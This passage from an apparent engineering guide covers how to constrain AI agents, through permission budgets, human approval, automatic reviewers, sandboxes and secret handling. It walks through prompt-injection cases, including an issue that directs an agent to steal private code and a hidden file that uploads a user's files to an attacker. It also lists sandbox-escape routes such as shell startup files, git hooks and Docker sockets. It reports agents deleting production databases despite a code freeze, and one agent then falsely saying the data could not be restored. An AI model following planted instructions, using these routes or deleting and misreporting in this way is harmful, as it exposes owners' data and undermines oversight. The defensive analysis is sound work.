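| Envelope | Sets the most the agent may get without a change of policy | Read and write code in all 50 repositories; open pull requests |
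| Ceiling | Forbids certain actions and combinations at any price | No deletion or administration; no session with all three Rule of Two properties |
| Lease | Ends each extra permission automatically | At most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
| Budget | Pays for extra permissions while the agent holds them | 600 units, refilled at 5 units a minute |

The envelope does the same job as Noyan's role ceiling, while the part called the ceiling in this design mostly forbids combinations. A trusted program called the issuer hands out the credentials and enforces all five parts. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every extra permission at once.

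The price depends on what the agent already has:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over every extra permission that the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three Rule of Two properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and s would be infinite, so the issuer refuses.

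Suppose the owner asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. Strangers can open issues there, so the session already has untrusted input.

1. At minute 40, the agent asks to read the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute.
2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and asks to write as well. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s rises to 3. The earlier request raises h for the new permission to about 1.22. The total is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
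3. At minute 52, it has finished the repair and gives up both permissions.

The job comes to 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240 units, at 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Most of the difference comes from giving up the permissions when the job ends. Holding both for only the job's 12 minutes would have come to 144 units, so giving them up on time reduces the total by 96 units, and waiting to request write access reduces it by another 51.

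The issuer shows these prices to the agent before the agent chooses an action. Parkinson and colleagues hope agents will then prefer plans that use fewer units, but they say models might ignore the prices or save units instead of finishing the job. The limits apply whether or not the agent cooperates.

In the second half of the example, the agent summarizes issues in the other public repository, and one issue contains an instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. Starting at minute 92, the agent requests read access to another private repository each minute. Private code is sensitive data, so s is 3, and the repeated requests raise h from 1.16 to 2.97. By the eighth repository, the agent is using 49.3 units of the budget a minute. The budget can't support a ninth, so the issuer sends the owner a request, which grows to cover 22 repositories. An owner who had asked only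 for a summary should find that suspicious. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

The budget didn't prevent the theft in this example, because the agent had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. The ceiling stopped the agent from publishing the code, because a pull request would have given the session its third property. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure and can't limit harm directly. They recommend putting anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

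Even as a limit on exposure, the budget is fairly loose. The agent can spend at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour, unless the owner adds more. With s at 3 and ignoring the surcharge for repeated requests, that is enough for read access to five private repositories for the whole hour. A smaller budget would be safer but would interrupt more legitimate work.

An attacker could also stop the owner's tasks without stealing anything, by injecting an instruction that makes the agent waste its budget. The prices may reveal which repositories contain sensitive data. The issuer can count only the permissions it hands out, so the agent could use a forgotten key in a configuration file without spending any of its budget.

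### Information already read

Withdrawing a permission to read doesn't erase what the model has already read, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this limit for PORTICO. After the reporting assistant loses `search_complaints`, it can still put a customer's complaint that it has already read into any later call that accepts text.

This is why elastic least privilege counts every property a session has ever had. In the example, the agent tries again to open a pull request at minute 125, about 15 minutes after it lost access to the private repositories, and the issuer still denies the request because the session has read private code.

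The count returns to zero only when the owner starts a new task and the system discards the old context, along with any saved memory and cached files. The issuer also can't track information the agent has passed to someone else's agent. For the complaints report, the company should keep the notification's fixed wording even after the search permission ends, and delete the assistant's working notes before the next task.

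## When to ask a person for approval

A permission sets in advance what an agent may do, while an approval is a person's decision about one action the agent is about to take. The person can therefore use information that nobody had when writing the rules. If the reporting assistant drafts a reply to Northfield Foods, a rule can check the recipient's address, but it may take the sales manager to notice that the reply promises a refund the company never agreed to.

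Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products ask a person for approval. Approval fails when the person doesn't look at the request, the request omits the harmful part of the action, the agent can answer the request itself, or the action that runs differs from the one approved.

### What the 93 percent figure shows

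Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its requests, according to a widely repeated figure. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the figure to "one vendor". It comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give the period, the number of prompts or the method of counting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

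Most requests from a coding agent are routine and deserve approval, so neither number shows that users are careless. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI examined every request in a sample of internal traffic and approved 99.1 percent of them (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The useful measure is how many harmful requests people approve.

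Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic replacement for these prompts, so developers may do better in real work. The decline over a session is still good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many prompts.

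Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61 percent.

### How often to ask, and about what

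Asking before every tool call lets a person judge the exact arguments, but it produces the most prompts. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

An agent can ask once per task, by having a person approve a plan or a permission table before work starts. People may engage more with this kind of request, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, although many may just want a different plan. At that stage, the person can't check tool-call arguments that the agent hasn't chosen yet.

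Asking for approval once per session is the most convenient option but the least safe. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Copilot CLI both offer broader approvals as well as one-off ones, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" choices keep widening an agent's access, and that products have no good way to narrow it again. If a user wants to approve similar calls together, the approval should apply only to a specific recipient or folder, cap any amount and expire soon.

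For most work, it makes sense for a person to approve the permission table once and for the agent to ask again only before calls with serious consequences. A tool's name doesn't reliably show which calls those are. For example, `git push` can update the agent's own branch or overwrite a colleague's work.

Sorting actions by consequence isn't enough, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately. Another wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants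 chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked, so somebody has to choose "never" for actions that no task needs.

### What the request should show

A trusted program should write the approval request from the tool call itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description but refused when they saw the actual recipients. Across 23 attacks, showing them the actual tool call raised the share they caught from 30 to 98 percent. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the improvement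 for human approvers may be smaller.

Even the exact text of a command may not show an approver what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

Sometimes the danger lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine. The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

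| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from showing more information. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, where people have less reason to stay alert.

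### A channel the agent can't answer

If the agent asks "reply yes to continue" in a chat, anyone who can post there can approve the action, perhaps including the agent. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that avoids this:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine, which stores the call.
2. The gateway writes the request from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked untrusted.
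3. The user approves with a passkey, which signs a digital fingerprint of that exact call.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

In four of the eight cases that Kodathala and colleagues could measure, agent frameworks allowed someone to change an action after the user had approved it. Approving actions on a phone gave no measurable benefit over using a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer, though the attacker never controlled that computer's screen in the tests.

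MCP's elicitation feature lets a server send the user a question. In the same study, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical questions, because the server writes the text. A company shouldn't treat the user's answer as approval of a particular payment.

The gateway should also limit how many approval requests an agent can send, since an agent could keep asking until somebody gives in. A refusal may not stop the agent either, because agents usually look for another way to do the same thing. If a user objects to publishing code, for example, the refusal should cover every way of publishing it.

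### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a language model that decides some requests in place of a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's reviewer, auto mode, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that a similar option in Codex changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits.

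In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer. The reviewer runs a fast check on most other actions and a slower check on anything the fast one flags. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Published error rates vary enormously with the test:

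| Reviewer | Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | Outside test, original requests | 67% |
| Codex | Outside test, original requests | 92% |
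| Qwen Code | Outside test, original requests | 80% |

The first four rows come from the companies' own tests. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The outside test, from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses deliberately vague requests, such as asking the agent to delete old test files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that the reviewers had to guess, because those rules appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

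When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component, the share of those 132 actions that the reviewers approved fell to between 8 and 26 percent. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents reran the tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company's own wording may work less well, but its permission table is a good starting point for writing them.

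Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the reviewing model. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This leaves out the agent's justifications for its actions and any instructions planted in web pages.

But withholding tool results also hides facts the reviewer needs. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. In the outside test, models that knew the permitted scope approved 60 percent of the out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, and 4 percent when they could. None of those results contained an attack. A trusted program could look up the job's owner and pass on only that field, which would give an attacker much less opportunity to influence the reviewer.

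Evidence from deliberate attacks is mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands.

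For routine requests, an automatic reviewer is probably better than a tired person. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### One day of the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent takes 500 actions in a day, all in one session. It makes 250 reads, runs 114 tests inside its sandbox and edits its own copy of the code 100 times, including one edit that deletes the failing test. The other 36 actions, or 7.2 percent, reach outside the sandbox, the same share as in an internal OpenAI example. They are 20 downloads of packages the project already uses, 12 pushes to the agent's own private branch, two installations of new packages, one push that overwrites a shared branch, and one upload of a log to a public website.

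| Policy | Prompts | Blocked without asking | Doubtful actions let through unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every edit and command | 250 | 0 | None, if the developer reads every prompt |
| Ask at the first use of each kind of action | 5 | 0 | Deleted test, both new packages, overwritten branch |
| Ask by consequence | 2 | 2 | Deleted test |

The 250 prompts would take the developer 68 minutes at 16.3 seconds each. By the afternoon, the developer might notice about as little as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. The second policy requires one approval each for editing, testing, installing, pushing and uploading, so a developer who approves an ordinary push also approves the one that overwrites the branch.

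The third policy requires approval for the new packages and blocks the overwrite and the upload. It doesn't catch the deleted test because it allows the agent to edit its own copy of the code, which is harmless until somebody merges it. A person therefore has to review the finished code before merging it. All three policies allow the 250 reads, so the agent must not have access to any file that contains a key.

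An automatic reviewer could handle the 36 outside actions instead. In OpenAI's example, three of every 10,000 actions stopped for the user. At that rate, the user here would get about one prompt a week. But at the 17 percent error rate in Anthropic's test, the reviewer would approve about one in six actions that went beyond the request.

### A rule for allow, ask or refuse

The system should first refuse anything outside the task's permission table, and an approval shouldn't override that. For the remaining actions, it can decide whether to ask a person based on whether someone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether untrusted text could have influenced the action or its arguments. Surapani and colleagues also base the decision to allow a call partly on the source of the content behind it.

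| Can someone undo it? | Possible loss | Only trusted content | Untrusted content involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Small | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Large | Ask | Ask |
| No | Small | Allow | Ask |
| No | Large | Ask | Refuse |

The last row calls for refusal because people approve too many unsafe requests for their approval to be the only protection against a large, permanent loss. If the owner wants the action, they can carry it out themselves.

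The reporting assistant can send its fixed notification without approval, because a customer's complaint can't change the wording. A reply to one customer needs the manager's approval, and the system should refuse to send it if the assistant has also read other customers' records. A small share order based on outside news needs the owner's approval, perhaps through the broker's own settings.

To decide what counts as a large loss, the owner can estimate when a prompt is worth the interruption:

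p × c × L > t

Here p is the chance that a request is harmful, c is the chance that the person catches it, L is the possible loss, and t is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and an interruption costs 50 cents. If the person catches 76 percent of harmful requests, as in the best version of Hossain and colleagues' test, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $660. If the person catches only 5 percent, the threshold rises to $10,000. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make the necessary ones less useful.

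The possible loss from an action has to include the possible losses from similar actions the agent has already taken. If nobody is available to answer, the action should wait or fail.

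## Limiting an agent that runs code

The coding agent has to run commands to repair a build, but a rule that allows `run_command` allows almost everything. In practice, a command is limited by which files its process can open, which addresses it can contact and which keys it can find.

Checking the text of each tool call isn't enough to limit an agent that runs code. PORTICO, which withdraws a coding agent's permissions when each step ends, needs a catalog that maps every call to the right resource and effect. But Santos-Grueiro notes that a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can touch many resources through a single tool. Reliable limits therefore have to come from the operating system, which handles every attempt to open a file or connection, and from the agent's credentials, which services check before granting access.

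### Why lists of permitted commands fail

Coding agents usually let a user approve commands by name. A rule that allows `npm test` is less restrictive than it looks, because npm runs whatever test command it finds in a file called `package.json`. An agent that can edit that file can make `npm test` run any command. A rule that allows `python` is even broader, because a Python program can do whatever the user's account can.

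Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which has much the same effect. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules and still sends the commands to its reviewer, but other modes apply them.

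Lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around, since there are always other ways to do the same thing. A rule against `rm`, which deletes files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting them. Patterns that match commands by name can also miss. Claude Code has a setting that names commands to run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic's documentation notes that the pattern `docker *` doesn't match `/usr/local/bin/docker` or a script that calls Docker internally. A miss is harmless there because the command stays in the sandbox, but in a list of forbidden commands it would let the command run.

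Command rules are still a reasonable way to make an agent ask for approval before `git push`. But they check the command's text before it starts, while a sandbox restricts the running process, whatever the command does.

### Files

An agent's write access is easier to restrict than its read access. A coding agent repairing a build needs to write only to its own copy of the code and some temporary files, so a sandbox can make everything else read-only.

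Read access is harder to limit than write access, because the compilers and libraries that commands need are spread across the disk. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a stricter beta option for Codex. A user can start with the `:minimal` setting, which covers the files that common tools need, and add only the project folder. Narrow rules override broad ones, so the user can make the project folder writable but block access to its `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

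A writable folder also contains files that other programs will run later. Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, can run scripts called hooks whenever someone commits. If the agent edits a hook from inside the sandbox, the hook runs with the developer's full access at the next commit. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to Git's hooks and configuration, to editor settings and to Claude Code's own settings. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only.

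Neither product can protect every file of this kind, because an agent may need to edit the build script to fix a build. If a developer then runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs without a sandbox, and the only real protection is to review the changes first.

A link inside the project can point to a folder outside it, so the sandbox must check where a path leads before allowing access. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports an accident involving junctions, one kind of folder link.

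### Network destinations

The safest setting is no network at all. But a build often needs to download packages, so the developer has to allow some addresses.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox on the developer's machine and checks the name of each destination against a list. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends. A program may also be able to disguise its destination by giving the proxy an approved name and then requesting a different site inside the encrypted connection. A company worried about this can supply its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

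Data can leave through an approved address too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work:

1. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without it.
2. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker.
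3. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy recognized an approved address and let the upload through, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now treats each address on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there. Allowing `github.com` therefore grants very broad access, because an agent with an attacker's token could push private code to the attacker's repository.

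The list of approved names also has to account for local addresses, because on many cloud machines a program can get temporary credentials by sending a request to 169.254.169.254. Claude Code's proxy refuses approved names that resolve only to addresses like this one, and Codex blocks local and private addresses unless the user allows them.

### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent with open network access can immediately send out anything it can read. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt asked Claude to read the file that holds AWS keys, encode its contents and send them to an outside address, and it listed these requests among ordinary setup steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. This was only one prompt, written by an expert, but the result shows why a model's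 own judgment is weak protection when the instruction comes from the user. Blocking access to either the file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

Hiding the keys isn't enough, because the agent has to read the source code, which may be confidential. Christodorescu and colleagues trace attacks on two other coding agents, Devin and Cursor, to both excess privilege and uncontrolled information flows.

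If a sandbox blocks only the network, an agent can still get around it, though not immediately. An agent that can write anywhere could add a line to the developer's shell startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. The agent could also edit the sandbox's settings to give itself more access in the next session. Claude Code lets users turn off its file limits while keeping its network limits, but Anthropic recommends this only when users trust the work not to widen its own access.

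### Processes

The limits on a command have to cover every process it starts. A test runner, for example, may start a compiler, a web server and a few dozen helper scripts. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex both apply their limits to these processes too.

A sandboxed command can still cause harm if it can get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Docker, for example, accepts instructions through a special file called a socket. A command that can use the socket can make Docker start a container with access to the whole disk, so allowing access to the socket practically cancels the sandbox. Apple Events, which let one Mac program control another, carry a similar risk, and Claude Code blocks them by default.

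Parts of the agent may also run outside the sandbox from the start. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. To restrict these as well, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or a standalone version of the sandbox.

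Just opening a project can run code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, an attacker put a settings file containing a hook into a repository. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has answered.

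### Computing resources

File and network rules do little to stop a runaway test from filling the disk or using up the memory, or an injected instruction from making the machine mine cryptocurrency.

Linux control groups can limit the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a program and everything it starts. Container tools offer these limits as options. In Docker, `--memory=4g --cpus=2 --pids-limit=256` allows 4 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 256 processes. The disk needs its own quota, and a timer should stop the job if it hangs.

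These limits cover only one machine. An agent with a cloud key could rent a hundred others, so the cloud account needs spending limits too. Telling the agent its limits also helps. Otherwise it may mistake an out-of-memory error for a bug and rewrite code that worked.

### Secrets

The best way to protect a key is to keep it out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version does this by splitting a job into a setup phase and an agent phase, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

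This doesn't help if commands need to log in while the agent is working. Claude Code can instead mask a credential. The command gets a placeholder, and the proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in requests to chosen addresses, much as a credential broker does for corporate systems. The user has to list each credential to mask, because Claude Code has no built-in list. If the user doesn't choose any addresses, the proxy makes the replacement in requests to every approved address.

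As with a broker, the agent can still misuse whatever access a masked token gives, so the token needs narrow permissions too.

### Containers, virtual machines and sandboxes

Several mechanisms can enforce these limits. They differ mainly in how much of the operating system they share with the rest of the machine.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Applies a profile of permitted files and connections to a process and its children | Shares the system's kernel; any other program that the profile lets it contact |
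| Bubblewrap (Linux) | Gives a process its own view of the files and network | Shares the kernel; sets no memory or processor limits |
| Landlock (Linux) | Lets a process permanently give up access to chosen files | Shares the kernel; can't filter by website name |
| Container | Packages a program with its own files, processes and resource limits | Usually shares the kernel; exposes any folder, socket or key placed inside |
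| Virtual machine | Runs a separate operating system with its own kernel | Exposes shared folders and permitted network services; uses more memory and starts more slowly |

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program out of the sandbox. A program in a virtual machine would also have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. For code execution on claude.ai, Anthropic uses gVisor, which falls between a standard container and a virtual machine. It runs containers but handles most of their requests in a separate layer instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel.

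These mechanisms don't always work well together. Bubblewrap often fails inside an ordinary container, and Claude Code's workaround considerably weakens the sandbox. In that situation, OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's inner sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. Malicious code in a project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login, so OpenAI limits the advice to repositories the user trusts.

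Virtual machines also have practical drawbacks. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out, leaving only the code it runs inside the virtual machine. Some customers also objected that they couldn't use their security software to inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can export its logs afterwards, but can't use that software to monitor it live.

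In Anthropic's experience, the standard components held up but its own additions failed, as with the proxy that let Cowork's files out. That is a good reason to use an existing sandbox instead of writing one. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments, so developers shouldn't rely on even an established sandbox to keep an agent from a powerful key.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

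Claude Code and Codex use much the same mechanisms, but only Codex turns them on by default. For Codex, the table describes the version that runs on the developer's own machine. The table draws on the companies' documentation and on *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarizes the August release.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
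| What it covers | Shell commands | Shell commands |
| Files it can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Files it can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Git data in the project | Writable, except hooks and configuration | Read-only |
| Network | No addresses approved at first | Off |
| If the sandbox can't enforce its limits | Runs the command without it | Refuses to run the command |
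| Who reviews requests for more access | An automatic reviewer, in most interactive sessions | The user |

The file and network rows for Claude Code apply only when the sandbox is on. Until then, a new session relies on auto mode's reviewer, which Anthropic says reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety. Anthropic documents the permission mode and the sandbox as separate controls. The permission mode determines whether Claude asks before acting, while the sandbox limits what an action can reach.

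Turning on Claude Code's sandbox still leaves two gaps. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside, subject to approval by the user or the reviewer. A rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a user who once allowed `curl *` has also allowed `curl` outside the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true closes the first gap, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false closes the second.

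Codex is stricter by default but somewhat less convenient. The agent can't commit its work without approval, because a commit writes to the `.git` folder. If a user turns on network access in the ordinary settings, that access is unrestricted unless they also turn on a proxy with a list of addresses.

A company can enforce these choices for everyone. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in one of two sandboxed modes. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Claude Code, an administrator can require the sandbox and prevent a repository's settings from loosening it.

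Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, because commands that stay inside the limits don't need approval. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. A developer who would have had 250 prompts in a day would get about 40, making approval fatigue less likely. OpenAI reports that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often in its auto-review mode than with manual approval, which would reduce 250 prompts to one or two. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because in auto-review mode an automatic reviewer handles most of the requests that the sandbox doesn't eliminate. Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevents.

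### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Development and production were not separated, so the agent could change the live database while working on the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate the two automatically. A login without the right to delete would also have protected the records.

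*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the second case, which happened during a routine job at a startup called PocketOS in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, found a key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that this took nine seconds, far too little time for anyone to step in.

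The key was in one of PocketOS's project files, so restricting the agent to those files wouldn't have prevented the deletion. The key itself needed limits, because it could delete both the production data and the backups. A key that powerful shouldn't be stored in the code, and deleting backups should require a different key. Letting the agent connect only to a list of approved addresses that left out the database's host would also have blocked the deletion.

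Anthropic reports that in one of its own long sessions, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode's reviewer caught the commands before they ran. The agent's access would evidently have allowed them, so only the reviewer prevented the damage.

### A configuration for the coding agent

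Suppose the coding agent works on one private repository. It needs to edit the code, run the tests, download packages and submit a repair. In Codex's permission profiles, the file and network limits could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "build-repair"

[permissions.build-repair.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.build-repair.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
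"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.build-repair.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.build-repair.network.domains]
"packages.example.com" = "allow"
```

The agent can read the files that common tools need and write only to a temporary folder and its copy of the repository. It can't change Git's data or Codex's settings, or read any `.env` file within three folder levels. The developer should start Codex in a fresh copy of the repository that contains no production settings.

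The one approved address is a package mirror, a server inside the company that holds copies of public packages. It should allow only downloads, and only from a fixed set of approved packages. Some mirrors fetch unknown packages from the public registry on request, so an agent could leak a secret by requesting a made-up package with the secret in its name. According to OpenAI, the line that enables the network doesn't start the filtering proxy by itself, so the developer should confirm that a request to any other site fails.

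The profile contains no GitHub token. The agent submits its work through a tool called `submit_repair`, which runs outside the sandbox:

1. The agent calls `submit_repair` with a short description of the repair.
2. The tool copies the changed files into a clean copy of the repository. It rejects any change to the files that control the company's automatic builds.
3. It commits the changes and pushes them to a branch named `agent/build-repair`, using a token that the agent never receives.
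4. The company's build server runs the tests on that branch.
5. A developer reviews the changes and merges them.

A fine-grained GitHub token can be restricted to one repository but not to one branch, so limiting an agent to one branch also requires repository rules that block it from updating the others. The agent needs its own account, because GitHub treats anything done with a developer's token as done by that developer, who may be exempt from the rules.

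The other layers are simpler:

| Layer | Setting |
|---|---|
| Processes | No Docker socket, and no MCP servers except the one for `submit_repair` |
| Computing resources | 4 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores, 256 processes, two hours |
| Secrets | None in the sandbox |
| Production | No credentials, and no network route |

The build server is the easiest part to overlook. It runs the agent's code at step 4, outside the agent's sandbox, and build servers often hold keys for releasing software to production. If builds of the agent's branch can access those keys, the agent can write a test that uses them. The company should make the keys available only to builds of the main branch, after a developer has merged the changes.

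With this configuration, the agent could still find a forgotten key in the code, as the agent at PocketOS did, but it couldn't contact the service that accepts the key. The developer still has to watch for bad fixes during code review.

A build will eventually need something that the profile blocks. If a tool needs another folder or address, the developer should allow just that and leave the sandbox on, because running the tool outside the sandbox grants much more access. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project. If the command runs outside the sandbox and the agent can edit that file, the agent can add instructions that Docker will carry out with the developer's full access.

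## Limiting an agent that trades

The limits on a trading agent have to apply before an order reaches the market, because a broker may fill a stock order in less than a second. That may leave no time for a person to catch a mistake, as a developer can when reviewing a code change before merging it. The broker is well placed to enforce the limits, since every order passes through its servers.

### What brokers enforce

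Robinhood, a US stockbroker, began accepting customers' own agents in May. By September 29, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were calling its tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). That is about 200 calls a day for each account, far too many for an owner to review, though most are probably requests for prices and balances.

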